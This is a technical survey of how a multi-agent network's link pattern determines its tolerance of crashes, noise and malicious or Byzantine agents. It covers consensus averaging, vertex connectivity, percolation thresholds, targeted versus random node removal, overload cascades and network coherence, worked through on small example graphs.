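# How the interaction graph determines a multi-agent network's tolerance of failures, noise and malicious agents

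## Agents, links and the ways they fail

A multi-agent network is a set of agents, such as robots, sensors, vehicles, computers or language models, that exchange information along links. Each agent usually works only from its own measurements and what its neighbours send. The network can often keep working after some agents fail. The number of failures, the amount of noise and the number of malicious agents it can tolerate depend on the pattern of links. Mathematicians and engineers have devised several measures of this tolerance, which often rank the same networks differently because each applies to a particular kind of problem and a particular way for agents to combine information.

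The subject draws on two research traditions. Since about 1980, computer scientists have studied how computers can agree when some of them fail or send false information, at first mostly in networks where every computer communicates directly with every other (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2023, *Graph-theoretic approaches for analyzing the resilience of distributed control systems*). The other tradition began in the 1960s, when statisticians and management scientists modelled how a panel of experts pools its opinions. Two decades later, researchers applied the same ideas to merging readings from many sensors, and then to vehicles and robots (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007, *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*).

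### The interaction graph

An interaction graph shows only which agents in a network receive information from which others. In a flock of starlings, for example, each bird steers by about seven of its nearest neighbours, however dense the flock. Young, Scardovi and colleagues (2013), in *Starling Flock Networks Manage Uncertainty in Consensus at Low Cost*, built interaction graphs from recorded positions in flocks of 440 to 2,600 birds, with a node for each bird and a link wherever one bird responds to another.

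Links in a flock are directed. A straggler at the edge watches the seven birds nearest to it, and quite possibly none of them watches it back, because each has seven nearer neighbours. A link from agent j to agent i means that information flows from j to i, as in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). Young and colleagues draw the arrow the other way, from the watcher to the watched, so their formulas must be compared with care. A graph is undirected when every link works both ways, as between two radios of equal range.

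The neighbours of an agent are the agents it receives information from, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. A path is a sequence of distinct agents in which each has a link to the next. An undirected graph is connected if a path joins every pair of agents. A directed graph is strongly connected if a path that follows the arrows leads from every agent to every other. Much of the theory starts from a fixed graph, but links can also change over time. Starlings, for example, change neighbours continually as they move through the flock (Cavagna, Duarte Queirós and colleagues, 2013, *Diffusion of individual birds in starling flocks*).

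For calculation, two matrices replace the drawing. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 in row i, column j if agent i receives from agent j, and a 0 otherwise. The Laplacian is L = D − A, where D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Take three agents in a line, with agent 2 in the middle and links 1–2 and 2–3:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

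Suppose the agents hold the values 2, 4 and 12. Multiplying L by this list gives −2, −6 and 8. Each entry is the total amount by which an agent's value exceeds its neighbours' values. For agent 2, that is (4 − 2) + (4 − 12) = −6. If all three agents held the same value, every entry would be zero. Multiplying each entry by the agent's own value and adding the results gives −4 − 24 + 96 = 68, which equals the sum of the squared differences across the two links, 2² + 8². These two sums are equal on any undirected graph, which is why the Laplacian is so often used to measure disagreement.

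### Five graphs on eight agents

Three agents are too few to distinguish the measures of tolerance, but eight are enough. The five graphs below are undirected, with agents numbered 1 to 8.

| Graph | Which agents have links | Number of links | Links per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Each agent and the next one round, with 8 joined to 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Star | Agent 1 and each of the others | 7 | 7 for agent 1, 1 for the rest |
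| Complete graph | Every pair | 28 | 7 |
| Two groups | Every pair within 1–4, every pair within 5–8, and the pairs 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, 4 and 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Second-neighbour ring | Each agent and the two nearest on each side of the ring | 16 | 4 |

The "two groups" graph is the eight-agent case of an example that Pirani and colleagues draw for any even number of agents. The second-neighbour ring is a natural comparison because the two graphs match on simple counts. Both have 16 links. In both, every agent reaches four others directly and the remaining three in two steps, and each agent's four neighbours have exactly three links among themselves. The graphs differ in their larger layout, with only four links between the halves of the "two groups" graph but six between two four-agent arcs of the second-neighbour ring.

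### Averaging with neighbours

Most of the theory concerns agents that follow one simple rule. At each step an agent looks at the differences between its neighbours' values and its own, adds them up, and moves by a small fraction ε of the total:

$$x_i(k+1)=x_i(k)+\varepsilon\sum_{j\in N_i}\bigl(x_j(k)-x_i(k)\bigr)$$

Here x_i(k) is the value of agent i at step k, and N_i is the set of its neighbours. The update for the whole network is x(k+1) = x(k) − εLx(k). With ε = 0.25, the values of the three agents in a line change as follows.

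| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Gap between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 5.875 | 8.875 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 3.906 | 5.969 | 8.125 | 4.219 |

The gap between the ends shrinks by a quarter at every step, and all three values approach 6, the average of the starting values. The average stays the same because whatever one agent gains across a link, the agent at the other end loses. Olfati-Saber and colleagues prove that agents converge to the average of their starting values on every connected undirected graph as long as ε stays below 1 divided by the largest degree. For two agents joined by a single link, that limit is 1, and at ε = 1 they would swap values for ever. On a strongly connected directed graph, the agents still reach a common value, but it is generally a weighted average in which some agents count for more.

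An agent has to know the largest degree in the network, or at least a bound on it, before it can choose ε. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries*, mention a variant that needs only local knowledge, in which each agent takes the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. On the line, the first step then gives 3, 6 and 8, which add up to 17, whereas the starting values added up to 18. The agents end at about 5.71, because agent 2, with its two links, has more weight. The two versions end at the same value if all agents have the same degree. Of the five graphs on eight agents, only the star would show a difference.

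### Why agreement is the test

Consensus is the process by which agents reach a common value through repeated exchange, and many tasks are forms of it. Robots that have to meet at a point need consensus on position, birds or drones that fly together need it on velocity, and sensors that merge their readings need it on the average. Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that vehicles keeping a formation, each at a fixed offset from its neighbours, can use the same rule with a constant added, and that the constant does not affect stability. Consensus is also easy to analyse, because the outcome depends only on the graph, the rule and the starting values.

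Agreement does not guarantee that the common value is useful. Suppose agent 3 in the line stays at 12 instead of averaging. Agents 1 and 2 keep averaging and drift up to 12, so the network reaches perfect agreement, but not on the average of the starting values. Under plain averaging, one agent can bring all the others to any value it chooses by holding that value. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives this standard weakness as a main reason for designing more careful methods.

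In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc and colleagues require that the normal agents, meaning those that follow the rule, converge to a common value and that none of them ever leaves the range of the normal agents' starting values. The final value therefore lies in that range too. LeBlanc and colleagues defend this as reasonable for sensors whose correct readings lie close together, and it probably is. But a value that meets both conditions can still be wrong. Three thermometers that follow the rule but are badly calibrated, reading 2, 4 and 12 degrees in a room at 20 degrees, meet them by settling on 6. When agents write code or answer questions, the quality of their work likewise needs to be scored separately from their agreement.

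### Crashes, noise and lies

The mildest failure is a crash, in which an agent stops sending and does nothing else. Suppose agent 3 in the line crashes after the first step, when the values are 2.5, 5.5 and 10. Agents 1 and 2 continue without it and converge to 4. If agent 2 crashes instead, agents 1 and 3 have no link left and stay at 2.5 and 10. A crash is therefore equivalent to deleting a node, and its effect depends on whether the remaining graph stays connected.

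Some papers use "crash" differently. In *Resilient Continuous-Time Consensus in Fractional Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013), a crashed agent freezes at its last value and its neighbours keep reading it, as when a robot stops moving but the others can still see it. This kind of crash is much more harmful. If agent 3 freezes at 10, the other two agents end at 10 as well. A theorem about crashes in one sense need not hold in the other.

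Noise is a different kind of problem because every agent still averages correctly. Small random errors enter at each step through poor measurements or gusts of wind, so the values never settle. They drift as a group, some distance apart, and the aim is to determine how large that distance is.

A malicious agent ignores the rule and can send any value, but it sends the same value to all its neighbours at a given step. A Byzantine agent may also send different values to different neighbours. If agent 2 of the line is malicious, it can drive agents 1 and 3 to any value, but the gap between them still shrinks by a quarter at every step because both receive the same number. If it is Byzantine, it can keep agents 1 and 3 from ever agreeing by always sending 0 to one and 20 to the other.

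Whether to plan for malicious or Byzantine agents depends largely on the hardware. A radio broadcast, or a camera trained on a robot's position, gives every neighbour the same information, so Pirani and colleagues pair such networks with malicious agents and point-to-point connections with Byzantine ones. Malicious agents are a special case of Byzantine agents, so a guarantee against Byzantine agents covers both. Theorists usually make the pessimistic assumption that agents of either kind know the whole graph, the rule and every value, and can work together.

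### How many bad agents, and where

Because the attacker is so powerful, an analysis must assume some limit on the number of bad agents. The F-total assumption allows at most F bad agents in the whole network. The F-local assumption allows at most F among each normal agent's neighbours, with no limit on the total. A theorem then specifies which graphs are safe under the chosen assumption. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) still uses the same two kinds of bad agent and the same two bounds.

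The F-local and F-total bounds can differ widely on the ring of eight. If agents 1, 2, 5 and 6 are bad, each of the four normal agents has one bad neighbour and one normal neighbour. The bad agents therefore satisfy the 1-local bound although they make up half the network, whereas an F-total bound would need F = 4. If only agents 1 and 3 are bad, agent 2 has two bad neighbours, so this smaller set is not 1-local. On the complete graph the two bounds are equivalent, because every normal agent has all the others as neighbours.

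The number of bad agents that a 1-local bound allows depends on which agents the bound covers. LeBlanc and colleagues apply it only to agents outside the bad set. Suppose agents 3 to 8 on the ring are all bad. Agent 1 has one bad neighbour (agent 8) and so does agent 2 (agent 3), so six bad agents out of eight still count as 1-local. Liao and colleagues apply the bound to every agent, including the bad ones. Agent 4 has bad agents on both sides, so this set violates their version, which allows at most four bad agents on the ring.

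F-total suits an attacker who can compromise only a fixed number of agents. F-local makes more sense for a large network, where the number of compromised agents is likely to grow with the network's size, and Pirani and colleagues give this as the reason several algorithms use it. But F-local assumes that the bad agents are spread out, and an attacker may concentrate them instead.

Attacks can do more damage than random failures because an attacker can choose which agent to remove. If one of the star's eight agents fails at random, there is a seven in eight chance that it is an outer agent, which leaves the other seven connected. An attacker would remove agent 1, at the centre, which leaves the other seven with no links. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, found the same contrast in a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of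 the nodes at random did not change the average length of the shortest path between two nodes, while removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it.

In artificial networks of 10,000 nodes where all nodes had roughly the same number of links, removing the highest-degree nodes had about the same effect as removing nodes at random. This result applies only to attackers who choose nodes by degree alone. On a ring, all degrees are equal, so degree gives an attacker no useful information, but one who looks at the whole graph can still cut the ring in two by removing two agents on opposite sides. Guarantees against attackers therefore assume the worst possible choice of agents, and they can be far too pessimistic for random faults.

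### Thresholds and graded measures

One kind of tolerance measure is a threshold, the largest number of agents that can fail or lie without breaking some guarantee. Vertex connectivity, the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects the graph, leads to thresholds of this kind. So do the conditions for W-MSR, a rule by which agents discard extreme values before they average. Up to the threshold, the guarantee holds whichever agents are bad. Above it, at least one choice of bad agents does damage, though most may be harmless. In a star of eight agents, for example, the threshold for staying connected is zero because a crash of the hub disconnects the rest, but a crash of any one of the other seven leaves the rest connected.

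A graded measure gives the amount of error at a given level of noise. Suppose each agent in the earlier example of three agents in a line picks up an independent random error of variance 1 at every step. The gap between agents 1 and 3 shrinks to three quarters of its size at each step and receives two new errors, so its variance settles at 2/(1 − 0.75²), or about 4.6. With a link between agents 1 and 3, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step, and the variance falls to 2/(1 − 0.25²), or about 2.1. Doubling the noise doubles the gaps on both graphs, and no guarantee breaks at any particular noise level.

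The same extra link also raises a threshold, because the triangle stays connected after losing any one agent, while the line is disconnected if it loses its middle agent. The two kinds of measure are related through connectivity, since the score that Young and colleagues use for a flock's robustness to noise is zero exactly when the graph is not connected. Among connected graphs, one measure can improve without the other, so a link that helps against noise may not help against a malicious agent.

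## Staying connected when agents are lost

The vertex connectivity κ of a graph is the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects it. When agents crash and go silent, the network stays connected after any κ − 1 crashes, but some set of κ crashes disconnects it. Removing agents never disconnects a complete graph, so by convention κ = n − 1 for a complete graph of n agents.

Ellens and Kooij (2013), in *Graph measures and network robustness*, a survey of fourteen measures, relate κ to two simpler counts. The edge connectivity κₑ is the smallest number of links whose removal disconnects the graph, and the minimum degree δ is the number of links of the least-connected agent. On every graph,

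$$\kappa\le\kappa_e\le\delta$$

The right-hand inequality holds because cutting all the links of the agent with the fewest links isolates it. The left-hand inequality holds because removing an agent also removes all of its links, so disconnecting the network takes no more agent removals than link removals.

The three numbers are equal on each of the five eight-agent graphs: 1 for the star, 2 for the ring, 4 for both graphs with 16 links, and 7 for the complete graph. On other graphs they can differ widely. If two groups of four agents, each with a link between every pair, are joined by a single link, every agent has at least three links, but κ and κₑ are both 1. If the groups instead share one agent, an attacker has to cut three links to split the network, but can still split it by removing only the shared agent. The number of links per agent is the easiest thing for a designer to check,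 but it can badly overstate the network's tolerance.

### Disjoint paths

In 1927 Karl Menger proved that, for two agents with no direct link, the smallest number of other agents whose removal separates them equals the largest number of paths between them that share no other agent. In the "two groups" graph, agents 1 and 6 have no direct link but have four such paths: 1–5–6, 1–2–6, 1–3–7–6 and 1–4–8–6. If any three other agents crash, at least one path remains intact. For an incomplete graph, κ is the number of such paths between the unlinked pair that has the fewest. A similar theorem relates κₑ to paths that share no link.

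Standard algorithms count disjoint paths quickly, so κ is easy to compute even on large graphs. Disjoint paths also help against lying agents, because f liars can corrupt at most f of the paths. This is why exact agreement requires κ ≥ 2f + 1.

κ is a rather coarse summary of a whole network. A thousand densely connected agents plus one with a single link have κ = 1, even though one crash can at most cut off that last agent. Ellens and Kooij want a measure of robustness to improve with every added link, but κ often stays the same. Adding a link between agents 1 and 5 in the ring of eight, for example, leaves κ at 2 because agent 2 still has only two links.

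### Random losses on the small graphs

With eight agents, one random crash disconnects the star with probability 1/8 and never disconnects the ring, so the ring is the better graph as measured by κ. But two random crashes are more likely to disconnect the ring than the star. The ring splits unless the two lost agents are adjacent, so 20 of the 28 possible pairs disconnect it (71%). The star splits only if one of the lost agents is the hub, which is true of 7 pairs (25%).

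Whether the star or the ring is safer depends on how often agents fail. If each agent crashes independently with probability 1%, the survivors are disconnected about 1% of the time on the star and 0.2% of the time on the ring. If that probability is 10%, they are disconnected 10% of the time on the star and 14% on the ring. Ellens and Kooij discuss the same effect for link failures. They use the reliability polynomial, which gives the probability that a graph stays connected when each link works with probability p. When p is close to 1, ranking graphs by this probability agrees with ranking them by edge connectivity, but the order of some pairs reverses as p falls.

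The two graphs with 16 links both have κ = 4, and they tolerate random loss almost equally well. Of the 70 ways to remove four agents, 14 disconnect the "two groups" graph and 12 disconnect the second-neighbour ring. For any other number of lost agents, the number of ways to disconnect the graph is the same for both.

### The critical fraction of random losses

Requiring every survivor to stay connected is too strict for a network of thousands of agents. In a large random graph with an average of four links per agent, about 2% of agents have no links even before any failures. A more useful test is whether most survivors still belong to one large connected part. The review *The structure and function of complex networks* calls the share of nodes in the largest connected part perhaps the simplest indicator of resilience.

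Percolation theory, a branch of physics, studies how a large connected part of a network forms and disappears. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* illustrates it with a square lattice that loses crossings at random. A few losses leave small holes, but once the fraction lost passes a critical value, the lattice abruptly breaks into small fragments.

*Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2000) derives the critical fraction for networks that are random except for the number of links each node has. The argument amounts to following a randomly chosen link to the agent at its end and counting that agent's other links. An agent with k links is k times as likely to be at the end of the link as an agent with one, so the agent reached has ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ links on average, where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. One of these is the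 link just followed, which leaves an average of ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1 others.

If a fraction f of agents crash at random, each onward link leads to a survivor with probability 1 − f. A large connected part persists as long as each step leads, on average, to more than one further survivor. At the critical fraction the average is exactly one:

$$(1-f_c)\left(\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}-1\right)=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f_c=1-\frac{1}{\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle-1}$$

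In a random graph where every pair of agents is equally likely to be linked, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. With a mean degree of 4, ⟨k²⟩ = 16 + 4 = 20 and ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ = 5, so the critical fraction is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Three quarters of the agents have to crash before the large connected part disappears. If every agent has exactly four randomly placed links, the ratio is 4 and the critical fraction falls to about 0.67, so unequal degrees help slightly against random loss.

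The formula fails badly when the links are not random. If the second-neighbour ring is extended to 10,000 agents, each agent still has four links and κ is still 4, but any two adjacent losses make a gap that no link crosses. If 10% of the agents crash at random, about 90 such gaps split the 9,000 survivors into pieces of about 100 each. With the same four links per agent placed at random, the same loss would cut off only about one survivor. The critical fraction is zero for an infinite ring of this kind and about 0.41 for a square lattice, where agents also have four links. Robots and sensors that link to whatever is within radio range are closer to the lattice than to the random graph, so the 0.75 is probably too optimistic for them.

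### Why networks with hubs survive random loss

Many real networks have a few nodes with very many links. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links falls roughly as k^−γ. When γ is between 2 and 3, the mean degree levels off as the network grows, but the mean squared degree ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing because the largest hubs dominate it. The critical fraction therefore approaches 1.

For the Internet, Cohen and colleagues took γ ≈ 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1. In a network of a million nodes, the largest hub then has about 10,000 links, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is about 100, and the critical fraction is about 0.99. If 99% of all nodes fail, a surviving hub of that size still has about 100 working links. In their simulations with γ = 3.5, where hubs are much rarer, the network broke apart when about half of its nodes were removed.

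A large connected part may contain only a minority of the surviving nodes. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, Link, LaViolette and colleagues (2005) simulated networks of about a million nodes with the same exponent and minimum degree. The largest connected part held only 60% of the nodes before any failure. It held 25% of the survivors after half the nodes had failed, and it vanished when about 90% of all nodes had failed, well short of 99%.

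Most of the gap between 90% and 99% seems to come from the size of the largest hub. Link and colleagues cut off the degree distribution where the expected number of nodes drops below one, which is at a degree of about 220 for a million nodes. With that limit instead of 10,000, the formula gives a critical fraction of 0.90. Physical agents can serve only a limited number of neighbours, so the 90% figure is the better guide for them, though it is calculated for far more agents than most robot teams have.

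### Random against targeted removal

Besides the Internet map, Albert and colleagues tested two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, they placed links at random. They built the second by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produces hubs.

In the network with hubs, randomly removing 5% of the nodes left the average shortest path unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. The large connected part broke up once 18% of the nodes had been removed, starting with the most connected. Under random removal, it shrank gradually as single nodes dropped off. Real networks broke up sooner under attack. The Internet map broke up after losing about 3% of its nodes, and a sample of 325,729 web pages did so after losing 6.7%.

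For the network without hubs, Albert and colleagues gave a single breaking point of about 28% for both kinds of removal. This conflicts with the formula, which puts the random threshold at 75% for a mean degree of 4. In a later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* (2002), Albert and Barabási present the formula and conclude that targeted removal breaks both kinds of network much earlier than random removal. They also describe a method in which a node's chance of removal depends on its degree. For a random graph with mean degree 4, that method gives a threshold of about 36% when nodes are removed in order of their original degree, highest first, which is about half the threshold for random removal.

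Attacking hubs is effective mostly because removing a hub also removes its many links. According to a formula in the same review, the best-connected 1% of nodes hold about 22% of all link ends when γ = 2.5. The attack is therefore far less efficient when measured by links destroyed than by nodes removed. Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume re-derived the main results in *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, making the approximations explicit and checking the results by experiment. They conclude that the differences between random loss and attack, and between networks with and without hubs, are real but much less striking than researchers generally think.

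A more basic objection is that a hub's degree does not determine where it sits in the network. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argued that the model puts the Internet's hubs in the wrong place. A router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones. Routers at the core therefore have a few fast links, and the routers with the most links sit at the edge, where they collect slow connections from customers. Destroying such a hub cuts off its customers and hardly affects anyone else.

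This objection is strong for routers but weaker for the 3% figure, because that figure comes from a map of autonomous systems, the separately run networks that make up the Internet. Many of the hubs on that map are large carriers that pass traffic between other networks. But Link and colleagues point out that Internet operators fix faults as they occur, and neither the maps nor a model of simultaneous failures includes these repairs.

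### Scores from simulated attacks

κ and the critical fraction each describe one point in a network's decline. A simulated attack follows the whole of it. The usual procedure is to remove agents one at a time, record the size of the largest connected part after each removal, and take the average:

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}S(q)$$

Here S(q) is the share of the original n agents in the largest connected part after q removals. The review *Network resilience* (2020) gives the version for large networks, with an integral in place of the sum.

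On the star, an attack that removes the hub first leaves seven isolated agents. S(q) is therefore 1/8 for q = 1 to 7 and 0 for q = 8, so R = 7/64, or 0.11. The highest score for eight agents is 28/64, or 0.44, which a network reaches if the surviving agents always stay connected to each other. The table gives R for the most damaging order of removal and the average R over all orders.

| Graph | κ | R, most damaging order | R, average over random orders |
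|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Two groups | 4 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Second-neighbour ring | 4 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Complete graph | 7 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Under attack, the ring scores more than twice as high as the star, but under random loss they score almost the same. R can also change when the percolation threshold does not. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge describe networks in which rewiring about 5% of the links improved robustness to attack by roughly 50% while the threshold stayed the same. The most robust designs resembled an onion, with a core of hubs surrounded by layers of progressively less-connected nodes, and nodes linked mostly to others of similar degree.

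A simulated value of R holds only for the order of removal used, whereas κ depends only on the graph and covers every possible attacker. On a ring, for example, the R for an attack that removes agents by degree depends on how the program breaks ties. R also gives the last few losses as much weight as the first few, although a network of 1,000 agents has usually stopped being useful long before only three remain.

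The worst attack on a network is hard to simulate because it is hard to find. An algorithm can quickly find the smallest set of agents whose removal disconnects a graph, but often that set only cuts off one poorly connected agent. Breaking the whole graph into small pieces does more damage, but finding the smallest set that does this is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Researchers therefore use approximate methods called dismantling algorithms. The set that a dismantling algorithm finds gives only an upper bound on the number of agents an attacker must remove, so a smaller set may still exist.

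### Connected but not working

Under all of these measures, a network still works if its remaining agents are connected. This can be quite wrong for networks that carry traffic. Suppose each pair of agents on the ring of eight exchanges one unit of traffic by the shortest route, split evenly where two routes tie. Each agent then relays 4.5 units for others. If agent 8 crashes, the other seven form a line. Agent 4 now relays 9 units, twice as much as before, and agents 3 and 5 each relay 8.

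If every agent can handle only 50% more than its normal load, agents 3, 4 and 5 all fail. This leaves two pairs, 1–2 and 6–7, with no link between them. One crash has disabled half the network, although κ = 2 guarantees that the graph stays connected after any single loss. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) studied this kind of cascade in large random networks. When spare capacity was low, there was a critical initial attack size at which losing one more node could make the whole network collapse. More spare capacity let the networks withstand larger attacks.

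Even without overload, routes lengthen as a network nears the threshold at which it breaks apart. In *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), Cohen, Erez and colleagues argue that near this threshold the typical distance across the largest connected part grows as the square root of its size, whereas in an intact random network it grows only as the logarithm. For 10,000 nodes, that means on the order of 100 steps instead of about seven.

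Average path length is an awkward measure of this damage because it falls again once the network has broken into small pieces. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks* instead averages 1/distance over all pairs of nodes, counting pairs with no path as zero. By this measure, networks with hubs also tolerate random loss well but attacks poorly. The review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, as summarized by the Chinese science site Swarma, recommends judging attacks by their effect on the function the network performs, since an attack designed around the task may do more harm than one designed around the graph alone.

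When agents average their values, a crash mostly delays agreement. One crash on the ring lowers the algebraic connectivity, which sets the speed of averaging, from 0.59 to 0.20, so the remaining disagreement takes about three times as long to fade. Losing the crashed agent's information can do more harm than the delay. If only that agent could see the target, and it crashed before sending anything, the other seven still reach agreement, but their common value contains no information about the target, and a higher κ would not have prevented this.

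## Noise and effective resistance

Steady-state disagreement, written H, measures how far apart noise keeps the agents. It is the long-run variance of their values around the common mean, averaged over the agents. Many papers call it network coherence, although a lower value means the agents stay closer together. H equals the square of the system's H2 norm divided by the number of agents. The H2 norm, from control theory, is a general measure of how strongly noise entering a system appears in its output.

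### From noise to a formula

The calculation is simplest in continuous time, where the averaging rule gives each agent's rate of change and noise is added to it:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_{j\in N_i}(x_j-x_i)+\sigma w_i(t)$$

Here w_i is white noise, whose value at one moment is unrelated to its value at any other. Each agent's noise is independent of the others' and adds a random amount with variance σ²Δt over a short time Δt.

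The agents all affect one another, so it helps to look for patterns of values that fade independently. On the line of three agents, multiplying by the Laplacian leaves (1, 0, −1) unchanged and triples (1, −2, 1). So without noise, a gap between the two ends fades at rate 1, and an offset of the middle agent from the other two fades at rate 3. These patterns are eigenvectors of the Laplacian, also called modes, and the rates are their eigenvalues.

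Every undirected graph of n agents has n modes at right angles to one another, and any set of values is a sum of them. In the first mode all agents hold the same value, and its eigenvalue λ1 is 0. On a connected graph the other eigenvalues are all positive. Let y_i be the amount of mode i present, with each mode scaled to length 1. Averaging shrinks y_i at rate λi, while noise of the same strength σ pushes it about. If y_i has variance v, then over a short time Δt averaging removes 2λi·v·Δt of variance and noise adds σ²Δt. The two balance when

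$$v=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda_i}$$

By Pythagoras, the agents' squared deviations from their mean add up to the sum of y_i² over modes 2 to n. Dividing the total variance by n gives

$$H=\frac{\sigma^2}{2n}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

For the line of three agents with σ = 1, H is (1/6)(1 + 1/3), or 0.222. Adding the third link makes both nonzero eigenvalues 3 and halves H to 0.111.

The sum leaves out the first mode because nothing returns the mean to its earlier value once noise has moved it. After time t, the mean's displacement from its starting value has variance σ²t/n on every undirected graph. A low H therefore means that the agents agree closely, but their common value can still drift far from their initial average.

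### Resistance between two agents

H also has an electrical interpretation. If every link is a one-ohm resistor, the effective resistance R_ij is the voltage between agents i and j when a current of one ampere enters at i and leaves at j. On the ring of eight, two opposite agents are connected by two four-ohm routes in parallel, so their effective resistance is 2 ohms. Two adjacent agents are connected by routes of one ohm and seven ohms, which gives 7/8 of an ohm. Extra routes lower the resistance even when they are longer than the shortest one.

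The current leaving an agent equals the total of the voltage differences to its neighbours, so the voltages satisfy Lv = current, with the same Laplacian as before. Solving for v divides each mode by its eigenvalue. If u_ki is the entry of mode k at agent i, the resistance comes out as

$$R_{ij}=\sum_{k=2}^{n}\frac{(u_{ki}-u_{kj})^2}{\lambda_k}$$

In the noise problem, mode k has variance σ²/(2λk) and contributes (u_ki − u_kj)² times that variance to the average squared difference between the two agents. Each contribution is σ²/2 times the corresponding term in the sum for R_ij, so the average squared difference is σ²R_ij/2. *Single-Chord Augmentation of Weighted Cycles for Algebraic Connectivity and Network Coherence* (Deng, Chang and Yang, 2026) also derives this result.

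The Kirchhoff index Kf is the sum of R_ij over all pairs. For any set of numbers, the squared differences over all pairs add up to n times the squared deviations from the mean. Applied here, this gives σ²Kf/2 = n·nH, and so

$$H=\frac{\sigma^2K_f}{2n^2}$$

Adding a resistor to a circuit can't raise the effective resistance between any two points. *Rearranging trees for robust consensus* (Young, Scardovi and Leonard, 2011) uses this fact to show that adding a link to an undirected graph always lowers H. The table gives H for the five eight-agent graphs with σ = 1.

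| Graph | Eigenvalues λ2 to λ8 | Kf | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 8 (seven times) | 7 | 0.055 |
| Second-neighbour ring | 2.59, 2.59, 4, 5.41, 5.41, 6, 6 | 13.8 | 0.108 |
| Two groups | 2, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6 | 14 | 0.109 |
| Ring | 0.59, 0.59, 2, 2, 3.41, 3.41, 4 | 42 | 0.328 |
| Star | 1 (six times), 8 | 49 | 0.383 |

The two graphs with 16 links differ in H by only about 1%, although the slowest mode of the second-neighbour ring fades 29% faster than that of the "two groups" graph. The "two groups" graph has one slow mode, a difference between the two halves, but H counts all seven modes, and the other six largely offset it. The highest resistance between any two agents is 2 on both the ring and the star, but only 4 of the 28 pairs reach it on the ring, compared with 21 on the star.

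### How size changes the ranking

The ring's advantage over the star disappears in larger networks. Yazıcıoğlu, Abbas and Shabbir (2019), in *Structural Robustness to Noise in Consensus Networks*, give these formulas for σ = 1:

$$H_{\text{ring}}=\frac{n^2-1}{24n},\qquad H_{\text{star}}=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n^2}$$

With 100 agents, H is 4.17 on the ring and 0.49 on the star. The ring has the lower H up to nine agents, and the star has the lower H from ten agents on. The effective resistance between opposite agents on a ring of 100 is 25 ohms, while between two outer agents of a star it is 2 ohms at any size. The ring still has the higher vertex connectivity at every size.

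How fast H grows depends on the network's layout. In *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks*, Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues (2011) studied lattices that wrap around at the boundary, so that each agent has one neighbour on either side in every dimension. In one dimension, where the lattice is a ring, H grows in proportion to the number of agents. In two dimensions it grows as the logarithm of that number, and in three or more it stays bounded.

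| Lattice | Links per agent | H with 64 agents | H with 4,096 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional (ring) | 2 | 2.67 | 171 |
| Two-dimensional | 4 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Three-dimensional | 6 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The modes of a lattice are waves, and long waves fade slowly because neighbouring agents differ very little. A wave that spans N agents has an eigenvalue of roughly 40/N², so its variance grows as N². On a ring of N agents, a few such waves account for most of the total variance, so the variance per agent, H, grows as N. A cube with N agents along each side has equally slow waves, but their variance is spread over N³ agents. Most of H then comes from short waves, which are the same in a small cube as in a large one.

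Bamieh and colleagues proved that no linear rule makes H grow more slowly with the number of agents than plain averaging does, provided that every agent follows the same rule, uses only differences from nearby agents, and makes corrections whose variance stays within a fixed limit. Stronger corrections reduce H, but keeping it bounded on a ring would require their strength to increase in proportion to the number of agents. The proof doesn't cover rules that differ from agent to agent.

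These results are also evidence against judging large networks by algebraic connectivity alone. As the three-dimensional lattice grows from 64 to 4,096 agents, its slowest mode becomes 13 times slower, but H rises only from 0.10 to 0.12. This supports Bamieh and colleagues' conclusion that the slowest eigenvalue isn't a very meaningful measure of how large networks perform under noise.

### Agents that control acceleration

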